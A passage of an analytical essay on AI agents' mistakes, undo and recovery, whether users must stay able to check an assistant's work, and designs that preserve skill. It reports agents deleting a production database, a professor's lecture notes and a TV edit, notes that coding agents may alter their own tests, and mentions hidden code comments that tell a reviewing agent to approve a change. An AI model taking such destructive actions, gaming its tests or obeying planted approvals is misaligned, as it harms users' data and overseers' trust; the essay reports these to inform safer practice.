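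Two of the four conditions were easy to meet. Grigorev noticed quickly because the site was down, and the good state was obviously the one just before the command. But he no longer had a copy. AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported that he recovered the data with help from AWS.

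He had relied on backups that the same command could delete, and had never fully tested restoring one. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic process restores a backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

The law professor William Baude also recovered his files from a copy the agent couldn't reach. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and that he restored them from the version history kept by Dropbox, a file-storage service. Not everyone has such a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes months of lost work.

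An undo function may also cover only some of the ways to perform an action. Customers of the cloud company Railway who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, the deletion was immediate. An agent working for a company called PocketOS deleted a production database this way. PocketOS first heard that its data was unrecoverable but later got it back, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

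Incorrect data can go unnoticed for much longer than missing data, which people tend to notice because a site goes down or a folder is empty.

### A fault found three days later

Suppose that on Monday, a programmer at an online bookshop asks an agent to set up a new loyalty scheme. The agent edits twelve files, recalculates every customer's points in the database and emails customers their new balances. On Thursday, an accountant notices that the agent counted refunded orders, so some customers have too many points. By then, colleagues have changed three of those files, and customers have placed 600 orders, some paid for partly with points.

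To go back, someone has to know when the trouble began. If nobody does, programmers can test the version in the middle of the history, keep the half that must contain the first bad version, and repeat. With 64 versions since the last one known to be good, this takes six tests. But each test requires someone who can tell whether the results are correct, so a person who can't verify them can't use this method to find the version to return to.

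Then the three kinds of change need different treatment.

| What the agent changed | If someone finds the fault within five minutes | If someone finds it on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve files | Restore them all | Reverse the change in nine, merge three, and check that newer code still works |
| Database | Restore a copy from just before the change | Adjust the balances, because restoring the copy would erase 600 orders |
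| Email | Send a correction | Send a correction and deal with customers who have already spent the points |

Restoring the files is less simple than it looks in the table. A colleague may have built a new page that uses a function the agent added on Monday. Reversing the agent's change would remove the function and break the page, even if Git reports no conflict. By Thursday, it is probably better to leave the twelve files in place and correct the one calculation.

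Monday's copy of the database is still useful as a reference. The programmer can load it beside the live database, work out what each balance should have been, and subtract the error from today's balance. For example, a customer who should have received 200 points but got 500, and has since earned 50 and spent 400, now has a balance of 500 + 50 − 400 = 150. Subtracting the 300 extra points gives −150, so the customer has spent 150 points more than they were entitled to. Even with the saved copy, the shop has to decide whether to absorb the cost.

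If the agent had also deleted some old records, a 48-hour undo like Railway's would have run out on Wednesday.

### Does easy undo make checking unnecessary?

For some work, it is faster to try things than to inspect them if the user can reverse any mistake in seconds. A programmer trying out colours for a web page, for example, sees a bad result at once, and nothing has left the computer.

The claim fails when errors are harder to see. This example uses 100 serious errors by an agent and invented losses, measured in minutes of work. "Checking" here means looking at the result soon after the agent finishes.

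| When someone notices | Errors if the user checks | Errors if the user doesn't | Loss per error without undo | Loss per error with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 50 | 20 | 120 | 5 |
| Days later | 30 | 50 | 600 | 500 |
| Never | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A user who checks but has no undo loses 44,000 minutes in total. Adding undo cuts this to 35,250. But a user who has undo and stops checking loses 55,100 minutes, more than the user who checks without undo. Undo nearly eliminates the loss from errors noticed early, cuts the loss from errors noticed late by a sixth, and doesn't reduce the loss from errors that nobody notices.

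Checking takes time too. If the agent makes a serious error in 2% of its tasks, it makes 100 such errors in 5,000 tasks. Across those tasks, checking saves 18,400 minutes without undo, or about 3.7 minutes per task, and 19,850 minutes with undo, or about 4 minutes per task. In this example, undo makes a prompt check slightly more valuable because an error caught early then takes almost no time to fix.

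This is consistent with the earlier point that undo reduces the value of checking first. A user with a reliable undo has less reason to inspect an edit before the agent makes it, and can inspect the result straight afterwards instead. Undo can't reverse an email or a payment, so the user still has to check those first.

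## Must the user be able to check? The argument and the objections

Many people think that users should be the ones to check an assistant's work, and that assistants should therefore help them stay able to do it. Their case has five premises:

1. Assistants still make errors that matter.
2. Catching those errors takes an independent reference point.
3. The user sometimes has to supply it.
4. Some ways of using an assistant erode the user's ability to supply it.
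5. The time saved does not always make up for that loss.

If all five premises are true of a particular user and task, the assistant should preserve that user's ability to check. The argument doesn't cover everyone who asks a phone for directions, and critics have challenged each premise.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well AI models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question or decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

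In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

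A user, however, needs to know what share of the answers they receive are wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model gets right. The firm's net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, makes it possible to estimate this share.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
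| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than either Gemini model, and also many more wrong ones. A lawyer who can look up every statute might prefer it, because a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes. Someone with no way to check answers would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, which leaves more questions unanswered but gives fewer wrong ones.

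These are hard questions, and the firm removed the ones that had become too easy, so answers to everyday questions should be wrong less often. Newer models are not always safer, though. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, a large improvement on its predecessor's 92%, but Astra's successor guessed more often. A user who has learned how far to trust one version may have to learn again after an update.

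Models also make mistakes that no test of facts can reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but such errors matter for the argument because a better memory for facts would not prevent them.

### When the checker errs more than the assistant

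On many tasks, people now make more mistakes than the assistant does, so it is unclear why they should check its work.

In an invented example, an assistant answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 2% wrong. A person working alone would get 10% wrong, and their mistakes are independent of the assistant's. The person disagrees with 180 of the assistant's 200 wrong answers, but also with 980 of its 9,800 correct ones.

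| What happens when they disagree | Mistakes left |
|---|---|
| The assistant's answer stands | 200 |
| The person's answer stands | 1,000 |
| Someone looks into it and settles it correctly | 20 |

The objection is right about overruling, because a person who always insists on their own answer makes the result five times worse. But a much weaker checker whose mistakes are independent can still remove nine-tenths of the assistant's mistakes if there is a reliable way to settle disagreements, such as running the program or opening the statute book. This takes work, since about five in six of the 1,160 disagreements are false alarms. If each side has only an opinion and nobody can settle the disagreement, the weaker checker should usually defer to the assistant.

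### The case for leaving review to machines

Programmers usually get an independent check by having a colleague read a change before it joins the shared code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should do most of this work because human review is slow, shallow and unable to keep up.

Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and a change often waits more than a day for a useful response. Research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of the change. Another study there concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

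Agents can produce more changes than people have time to review. Suppose five developers together produce 20 changes a day and each change takes half an hour to review, so each developer reviews for two hours. If agents triple the output, that rises to six hours. To get back to two, the developers must cut each review to ten minutes. Monperrus therefore calls having agents write code and people review it a dead end. Either changes pile up, or people approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass, and everyone believes that someone has checked.

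An agent, by contrast, can read the whole file, its tests and the history of every function involved. It can also fix the problems it finds and rerun the tests at any hour. On this view, a separate agent should review each routine change, and people should step in only when the agent is unsure or the risk is high.

The complaints about people have better support than the claims about agents. *The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new data. Its main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects. The best agents solve more than 80% of them. But a solution counts as correct when it passes the project's tests, so the benchmark measures how well agents can satisfy a good outside check, rather than whether they can supply one themselves.

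To reduce missed defects, Monperrus would require several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree. The studies of shared errors suggest that this would probably help less than using the same number of independent reviewers. Monperrus proposes a reviewing model that specialises in security to catch flaws that the writing and reviewing models might both overlook. Agents should also say when they don't know, but the guessing rates above suggest that some leading models are still bad at this. An attacker can also hide a comment in the code that tells the reviewing agent to approve it, a problem with no full solution yet. Such a comment would only make a human reviewer suspicious.

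On GitHub, the share of accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, so practice has not simply moved towards less human review.

### What only the user can supply

Even Monperrus still relies on people for new architecture, for regulated code where a named person is legally responsible, and for changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agent. The last exception is broad, because few requests state everything the user wants. If a shop asks for free delivery "over $50", reading the code won't show whether an order of exactly $50 should qualify, so someone at the shop has to decide.

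Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people should stay involved because an instruction can leave out what an agent needs to know. An agent told to make an investment portfolio "more conservative" should make different changes for a retiree than for a recent graduate. As agents take on larger jobs, they face more decisions that depend on personal taste, an organisation's habits or a fact that only one person knows. Wang and colleagues argue that even if agents write nearly all code, people will still have to specify what they want and judge the results. They add that having the same AI write tests saves little of this work, because the user must then judge the tests too.

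The user doesn't need to read code to do any of this. A shopkeeper can write down five orders and the correct delivery charge for each before the agent starts, and another program can compare the agent's results with that list. So "the user must be able to check" may mean that the user needs the technical skill to find a fault, or only that the user needs to know what the right result would be. The argument for the second requirement is much stronger, because a colleague or a machine can often find the fault instead.

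### A healthcare platform whose owner could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how an operator without the technical skill or formal training of a software engineer used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice came to depend on. The platform supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled access control and backups in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared these accounts with six months of project records.

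The operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. One agent then wrote the code, and another, which had not seen the conversation, reviewed it. The operator tried the feature on a private copy of the system (a staging site) and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to the practice's live data. For difficult decisions, models from several companies answered the same question separately, and the operator compared their advice.

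| Substitute for reading the code | Result |
|---|---|
| Trying features on the staging site | Worked well for anything the operator could see |
| Recreating a known failure to see whether the test caught it | Gave evidence that a passing test meant something |
| Requiring the operator's approval for every release | Kept the final decision with a person |
| Monitors for the backups | Several confirmed that steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed |
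| An automatic audit | Stopped running without reporting a failure |
| A report of the share of checks passed | Left out checks that had produced no result |
| A monitor that repaired faults by itself | Mistook long jobs for failures and disrupted the practice's operations |

Missing checks are particularly easy to overlook. Suppose 20 checks should run, but 15 pass and five crash before reporting. A program that divides passes by reported results shows 15 out of 15, or 100%, although a quarter of the checks are missing. Comparing the number of results with the number expected would reveal the gap. This takes no programming skill, but somebody has to suspect the problem first.

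The case supports both sides. It fits Monperrus's claim that people can govern software without reading it line by line, and the operator's accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items from established security and privacy standards, though nobody had consulted those standards when creating the checks. The standards are public, so the models may have learned them in training. But the failures were concentrated where the operator could not see the outcome. It is easy to judge whether a booking page looks attractive, but a useless backup looks like a good one until someone tries to restore it. Even with a reviewing agent, the operator had to use judgement to work out what that agent had examined.

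Ferris and Bonilla compare this with the arrival of FORTRAN, an early programming language, in the 1950s. Programmers gradually stopped inspecting the machine instructions that translation programs produced. Other people found ways to check the translation programs themselves, including mathematical proofs of correctness and standard tests. The comparison is limited because a coding agent also guesses what its user meant and may change its own tests.

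The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, so it can't show that the workflow reduced the number of defects or made the platform secure. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have missed some of the same things.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the best case against the need for a human checker. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it against basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that one such proof, for a famous problem about stacking spheres, ran to 500,000 lines and took about 20 person-years to produce. In 2026, Anthropic's AI system took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, at 13 million lines, no human could review in a reasonable time.

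No person has to check a proof written in the proof language Lean, because a small program called the kernel does so, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI systems helped people find several in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean users therefore run proofs through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they won't all share the same bug. These checkers offer far more independence than a second language model can. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

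But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's standard natural numbers include zero, and if someone forgets to exclude it, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

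People would notice this slip because nobody could prove the result. A slip that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the formal version covered only n = 4, the kernel would accept a proof of a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago, and a careless reader might think the file contained the full theorem.

In a release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI in October 2026, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had files that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that they did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. According to the Xena blog, a Lean expert can usually, but not always, compare a paper's theorem with its Lean statement easily. To understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem,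 a reader would need to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the relevant ones.

Formal proof therefore makes the human part of checking much smaller but does not eliminate it. For a famous theorem, any competent mathematician can do that part for everyone. But when a small firm wants a proof that its payroll program is correct, only the firm can say whether the formal rules match its contracts. Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so a proof checker does not yet have anything to check it against.

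### Which losses researchers have shown

The claim that assistants erode the ability to check combines several claims with different support.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People learn less about a route or program when an assistant does more of the choosing or writing | Experiments show this for some tasks, soon after the work |
| Newcomers who get answers from an assistant learn less than people who practise alone | Randomised experiments show this for some tasks, mostly within minutes |
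| Experienced people lose a skill because they use an assistant | Best supported for pilots, conflicting for doctors and weak for drivers |
| Years of using chatbots weaken people's judgement in general | Mostly an inference from the other claims |

Writers often claim with too much confidence that relying on chatbots erodes users' skills. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) states in a heading that overreliance on chatbots causes deskilling, but the text below it says that users "may gradually lose" skills and motivation. The proposed mechanism is plausible. A spreadsheet shows its formulas and a search engine offers sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer, so its user gets less practice at weighing evidence. Less practice is a reason to expect a loss of skill, but only measurement can show that the loss occurs. Because the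 paper describes the decline as gradual and hard to see, a short study would miss it, which makes one lasting several years more necessary.

There is also a gap between this premise and the one before it. The knowledge that users most clearly have to supply is what they want, but the studies of programmers tested whether people could find bugs or remember code. A programmer may get worse at both and still know how refunds should work. People may also become vaguer about their own requirements when an agent fills in every detail they leave out, but the experiments on coding and navigation did not test this.

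For some people, technical skill is hard to separate from the ability to say what a good result would be. An engineer who has never written code that handles simultaneous payments may not realise that they need to specify what should happen when two arrive at once. In such cases, losing technical skill, or never gaining it, also damages the ability to describe a good result.

### Calculators and Otto's notebook

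Even if an assistant weakens a skill, a person who spends the saved time on something more useful may be better off, as the classroom studies of calculators suggest. People have given up many skills without regret. Few adults, for example, can still work out a square root on paper.

The calculator is a good precedent where conditions are similar. It almost never gets the arithmetic wrong, it works the same way every year, and a replacement is cheap. Most of the remaining mistakes are the user's own. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 and sees 24,960 should notice that the answer ought to be near 2,500 and that they mistyped something. So people with calculators no longer need to do long multiplication on paper, but they still need a rough sense of size. An AI model that gets a fifth of its answers to hard questions wrong, and changes with each update, leaves its user more errors to catch.

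The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a deeper objection in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga and is therefore part of his mind. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook makes as little sense as testing Inga with part of her brain removed.

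Their argument sets four conditions, however. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily consult it, trusts its contents without hesitation, and accepted each entry at some earlier time. An assistant may meet the first three, but its user has usually not seen or accepted most of what it will produce. Unlike the notebook, an assistant may also change overnight.

Even if an assistant counts as part of the user's mind, its errors still have consequences. If the address in Otto's notebook is wrong, he goes to the wrong street, whether or not the notebook is part of his memory. The theory may change who gets credit for a skill, but someone still needs a way to discover the mistake.

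Clark's more recent defence of AI, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), partly accepts this. Clark argues that people have always built tools into their thinking and that fears of mental decline are as old as Plato's worries about writing. But he also wants people to get better at judging when to trust which system, which is an ability to check systems rather than each answer.

Whether the time saved outweighs the loss of a skill depends on how serious a failure would be. In an invented example, an assistant saves a worker 110 hours a year. Without practice, the worker's skill fades, causing the loss of an extra 20 hours a year in a low-stakes job and 200 in a high-stakes one. Practicing for an hour a week, over 44 working weeks, would prevent three-quarters of those losses.

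| Choice | Net hours gained, low stakes | Net hours gained, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant, no practice | 90 | −90 |
| Assistant and weekly practice | 61 | 16 |

Letting the skill go makes sense in the low-stakes job, but in the high-stakes job it is worse than never having had the assistant, while practice preserves a small gain. No general answer about speed and skill could therefore be right for both workers. Counting hours also leaves out anything a person values for its own sake, such as being able to find the way home without help.

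### Relying on people who know more

Users might also object that they rely on others' knowledge all the time. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that this is often rational. If a patient has good reasons to believe that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the patient has good reasons to believe the diagnosis, even without understanding the evidence. A patient who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with worse beliefs. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it.

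A patient can have good reasons to trust a diagnosis without being able to judge it, so it can't be true that each user must be able to check everything. The patient's reasons come from other people who can judge the doctor's work. Examiners tested the doctor before granting a licence, colleagues see some of the doctor's decisions, and a court can ask another doctor to testify. Similarly, physicists can check their own part of an experiment, and a rival group may try to repeat the whole experiment.

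Trust in an assistant can rest on the same kind of support. A user who has never tested a model can rely on a firm that has, just as passengers rely on inspectors they never meet. Hardwig could reply that this only moves the dependence back a step, since the user must then trust the firm. That is true, but the answer to Hardwig requires only that enough people somewhere in the chain can compare the results with something other than the assistant's own output.

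This arrangement has some weaknesses when the expert is an AI model. A doctor who is wrong about a drug harms their own patients, and colleagues with other training may notice, but millions of people may get the same mistake from one model. Each user may also sensibly leave checking to others, and each firm may sensibly train fewer juniors, until too few people are able to check for anyone's trust to be well founded. This hasn't been shown to be happening, but the argument that each person is better off delegating doesn't rule it out.

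Outside experts also can't tell a user what the user wants. A panel of engineers could certify that a portfolio program runs exactly as coded, but a retiree using it would still have to notice if it bought the wrong kind of shares.

### Where each premise holds

| Premise | Where it holds | Where it is weak or false |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants make errors that matter | Hard factual questions, vague requests, and work that can cause serious harm | Arithmetic on a calculator, or a throwaway prototype |
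| Catching them takes an independent reference point | Plausible mistakes that look like correct work | Failures that announce themselves, such as a program that won't start |
| The user must sometimes supply it | Private facts, personal preferences, and jobs where no one else will look | Public questions that experts or a proof checker can settle |
| Some use erodes the user's ability | Newcomers who take answers without working on them, and anyone who must remember details of work they delegated | People who keep practising, or who never had the ability |
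| The time saved does not always repay the loss | High stakes, damage that nobody can undo, and assistants that may fail or change | Low stakes, cheap repairs, and skills that nobody needs any more |

All the rows apply to a trainee engineer who will soon be the only person on call for a hospital's systems. The trainee's agent can make serious mistakes that look reasonable, nobody else will be awake to catch them, and there is better evidence that trainees may fail to learn than that veterans will forget. An assistant for that trainee should preserve the chance to learn, even if the work goes somewhat slower. By contrast, a tourist with a charged phone and money for a taxi can rely on the phone's map.

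The argument also doesn't apply to the operator of the healthcare platform, but for a different reason. The stakes were high and the agents made mistakes, but the operator never had the technical skill that an assistant would be preserving. For the hidden parts of the system, the operator would probably gain more from having an engineer restore a backup and show that all the records are there.

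## Designs that aim to keep both speed and the ability to check

The trainee engineer on call needs an assistant that works fast and still leaves something to learn. Designers have tried to provide both in navigation apps, tutors and chatbots, and airlines have tried to get a similar effect from practice schedules. Four questions help in judging these attempts:

1. How much time does the design cost?
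2. Does it help people catch errors while they are using the assistant?
3. Does it improve what they can do later without the assistant?
4. Do people accept it, or do they switch it off?

A design can do well on one of these four outcomes and badly on another. A chatbot that makes users open a source may prevent a mistake without teaching them anything, while a tutor that withholds answers may teach well but lead pupils to switch to another chatbot. Researchers seldom measure all four outcomes, and they often leave out time, although saving time is the main reason to use an assistant.

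### Navigation that leaves some choices to the walker

An ordinary navigation app leaves the walker nothing to decide, so most redesigns give some of the work back. In a 2007 experiment, people found their way around a virtual building. Some always saw their position and others had to ask for it, and the program occasionally quizzed people about where they were. Having to ask and taking the quizzes both led to better knowledge of the building. Asking may not help by itself, though, because in Zurich the people who had to ask for their position did badly on the way back unless they had also picked their own landmarks. Few people would put up with quizzes on an everyday trip.

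In *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021), Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues asked 53 Microsoft employees and interns to find five places on the company's campus. Some followed ordinary spoken directions, which an experimenter gave because navigation apps could not place the turns on the campus paths accurately. The others used an app that played a continuous clip-clop sound, which seemed to come from the direction of the destination, and added a "ting" when they pointed the phone roughly the right way. They always knew which direction the place was in, but had to work out for themselves which paths led there.

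Afterwards, everyone pointed the phone towards the five places and marked them on an unlabelled map. The difference was large among the 24 interns, who had been on the campus for less than three weeks.

| Newcomers' average error | Spoken directions | Sound from the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing from where they had started | 37° | 17° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° |
| Marking the places on a map | 178 m | 86 m |

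Employees who had known the campus for at least six months pointed about equally well from the start whichever method they used. Choosing their own paths did not make people walk detectably further, and newcomers covered about 2.3 km with either method. The study had fewer than the 80 people the researchers had calculated they needed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The newcomers gained survey knowledge, which should help them find their way back, but none of them had to walk back. Users also couldn't tell from the sound that an address was wrong, because the app would play the sound from the direction of the wrong house.

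*Navig-AI-tion* (Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea, but its sound comes from the next turn instead of the destination, which is probably the most important change. The sound plays only when the walker faces more than 25 degrees away from the turn. An AI model also uses camera images of the street to add landmarks to the directions, as in "turn left at the fountain". Twelve people tried the full system, a version without the sound, and the spoken directions from Google Maps. They left the route least often with the full system, but pointed no more accurately afterwards. A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. Still, the result makes sense, because a walker who follows a sound to each turn doesn't have to choose a path.

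Navigation apps on most phones already offer a simpler option. They show the whole route on a map before the walker presses "start", and many people just follow that map. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) compared this preview with turn-by-turn directions on routes of about 1.5 km near an Australian university. The 195 students in the analysis tested one another, one walking while the other counted mistakes. People with the preview left the route 1.05 times on average, compared with 1.27 times for people with directions. Both groups looked at their phones about 13 times and afterwards drew 86% to 87% of the turns correctly.

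None of these differences was statistically significant. One method may still be better than the other, because the study was large enough to detect only a large effect, and detecting a medium one would have taken 368 people. The preview did no obvious harm, but it didn't have the learning benefit one might expect from making people read a map.

| Redesign | Time | Catching a wrong direction | Knowledge of the area afterwards | Acceptance |
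|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound from the destination | No times reported | Not tested | Better for newcomers | Not reported |
| Sound from the next turn | No times reported, but fewer departures from the route | Not tested | No difference detected | 11 of 12 people rated it highest |
| Route preview | Not measured | Not tested | No difference detected | 44% of 222 Americans surveyed preferred it, rising to 76% in familiar areas |

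The survey of preferences complicates the case for the preview, because only 30% of respondents wanted it in unfamiliar areas, where walkers have the most to learn.

Other designers keep the turn-by-turn directions and add landmarks. *Overcoming Spatial Deskilling Using Landmark-Based Navigation Assistance Systems* (2019) cites earlier studies in which drivers learned more about an unfamiliar route when the spoken directions included landmarks. In *LandmarkLens*, Li, Sechayk and colleagues (2026) highlighted useful landmarks in a virtual Tokyo for eight people with a poor sense of direction. With the highlights, people recognised more scenes and put nearly twice as many landmarks on their sketch maps, but they showed no detectable improvement in choosing which way to go.

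### Hints instead of answers

A tutor can hold back the answer to a problem, much as Clemenson's app held back the route. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in high-school mathematics with two tools based on GPT-4, a long-superseded model. GPT Base answered whatever pupils asked, while GPT Tutor had safeguards that guided them with hints. A third group of pupils had no AI, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the results relative to that group.

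| Tool during practice | Practice score | Later exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but the pupils who used them still learned no more than pupils without AI. Their practice scores, more than double those of the control group, would have given a teacher a badly inflated idea of their progress. (The pupils with GPT Base had no better idea, and did not realise that they would do worse in the exam.)

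Withholding answers also has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which the practice discouraged weaker learners and made them depend more on the system, while other learners found ways around the restriction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that favour guiding questions, but users who just want the answer can use the ordinary chatbot. An employer paying for finished code would soon abandon a tool that refused to produce any.

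### Feedback on how much the user hands over

Maier and colleagues looked for a way to protect learning while leaving the answers available. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without help. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only when explicitly asked.

Some people also received metacognitive feedback, which is feedback on how they were managing their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. It also suggested something to notice about their understanding. A bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell people how much help to ask for next time.

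Other people earned more points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were worth no money.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
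| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Across the two groups with feedback, people asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 17% across the two AI groups without it. They also scored between five and six percentage points higher on the test, or about a third of a question on a six-question test. The reward had no significant effect on either measure.

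The evidence that the feedback reduced requests and improved test scores is fairly weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.026 for requests and p = 0.030 for test scores. This choice was legitimate because they had announced it in advance, but the more usual two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores just includes no effect. Another trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

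With feedback, 38% of people asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as the 39% in the group with AI only. The feedback mainly reduced how often they asked again. People who had just asked for a full answer did so on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The reward discouraged people from using the assistant at all. They asked for any kind of help on 23% fewer problems than the group with AI only, and they found the work more effortful than people with feedback did. A learner who is stuck on a fraction problem and avoids even asking for a hint may not learn much from the extra effort.

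Access to the AI alone did no significant harm. Liu and colleagues had found harm in an earlier study that also used fractions, and the assistants' default settings may explain the difference. Liu's sidebar gave answers at once, and most people used it mainly for that. In the newer trial, by Maier and colleagues, people had to ask explicitly for answers, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. If having to ask protected them, this small change could protect users without removing access to anything. But the trial did not compare this design with an assistant that gives answers straight away. Participants also knew that a test without AI was coming, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out moderate harm.

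The trial's main results include ratings of effort but no completion times, and reading a message after every problem must take some time. People did not have to catch errors, because the researchers had tuned the assistant until every number it gave in their trial runs was correct. The test came immediately, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. The researchers also did not measure whether people would keep the messages switched on. Ten messages in one session may be tolerable, but a programmer who sees fifty a day will probably stop reading them, as programmers already do with permission requests.

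### Making people decide or check

Some designs make the person do something before accepting an answer. Maier and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. One such function makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so the AI's answer can't influence how they read the evidence the way the GPS position did on the Royal Majesty.

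How long it takes to form an opinion before seeing the system's answer depends on the task. A doctor can do it in seconds by looking at a scan before the software marks it. A programmer who had to write the function before seeing the agent's version would save no time, but writing down the expected result for two or three inputs takes only a minute and serves the same purpose. Trattner proposes a similar compromise for checking claims, in which the system shows the evidence first and gives its verdict only after the person has made a judgment. This proposal is part of an experiment that Trattner has designed but that has no results yet.

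Explanations can also prompt thought without requiring a separate step. Maier and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI phrased its explanation as a question. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, explanations of exercise advice also helped people with later decisions they made without the AI. These explanations contrast the AI's choice with the one the person would have made, which the AI has to guess. They take only a few seconds longer to read. People made the unaided decisions soon after the practice, so the benefit may not have lasted.

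Designers can also choose whether to offer a check or require one. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an assistant that spread misinformation. Participants either had no way to verify what it said, saw only a cue about verification, could verify if they wished, or had to verify. People trusted a chattier assistant more, but those who acted on the option to verify found the information less credible. This effect seems to depend on the act of verifying, since the cue was only something to look at.

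Lower trust was the right response here because the assistant was misleading people. The experiment can't show whether the same step would help people tell a good answer from a bad one or just make them suspicious of both. It measured trust immediately after use and didn't test what people could do later.

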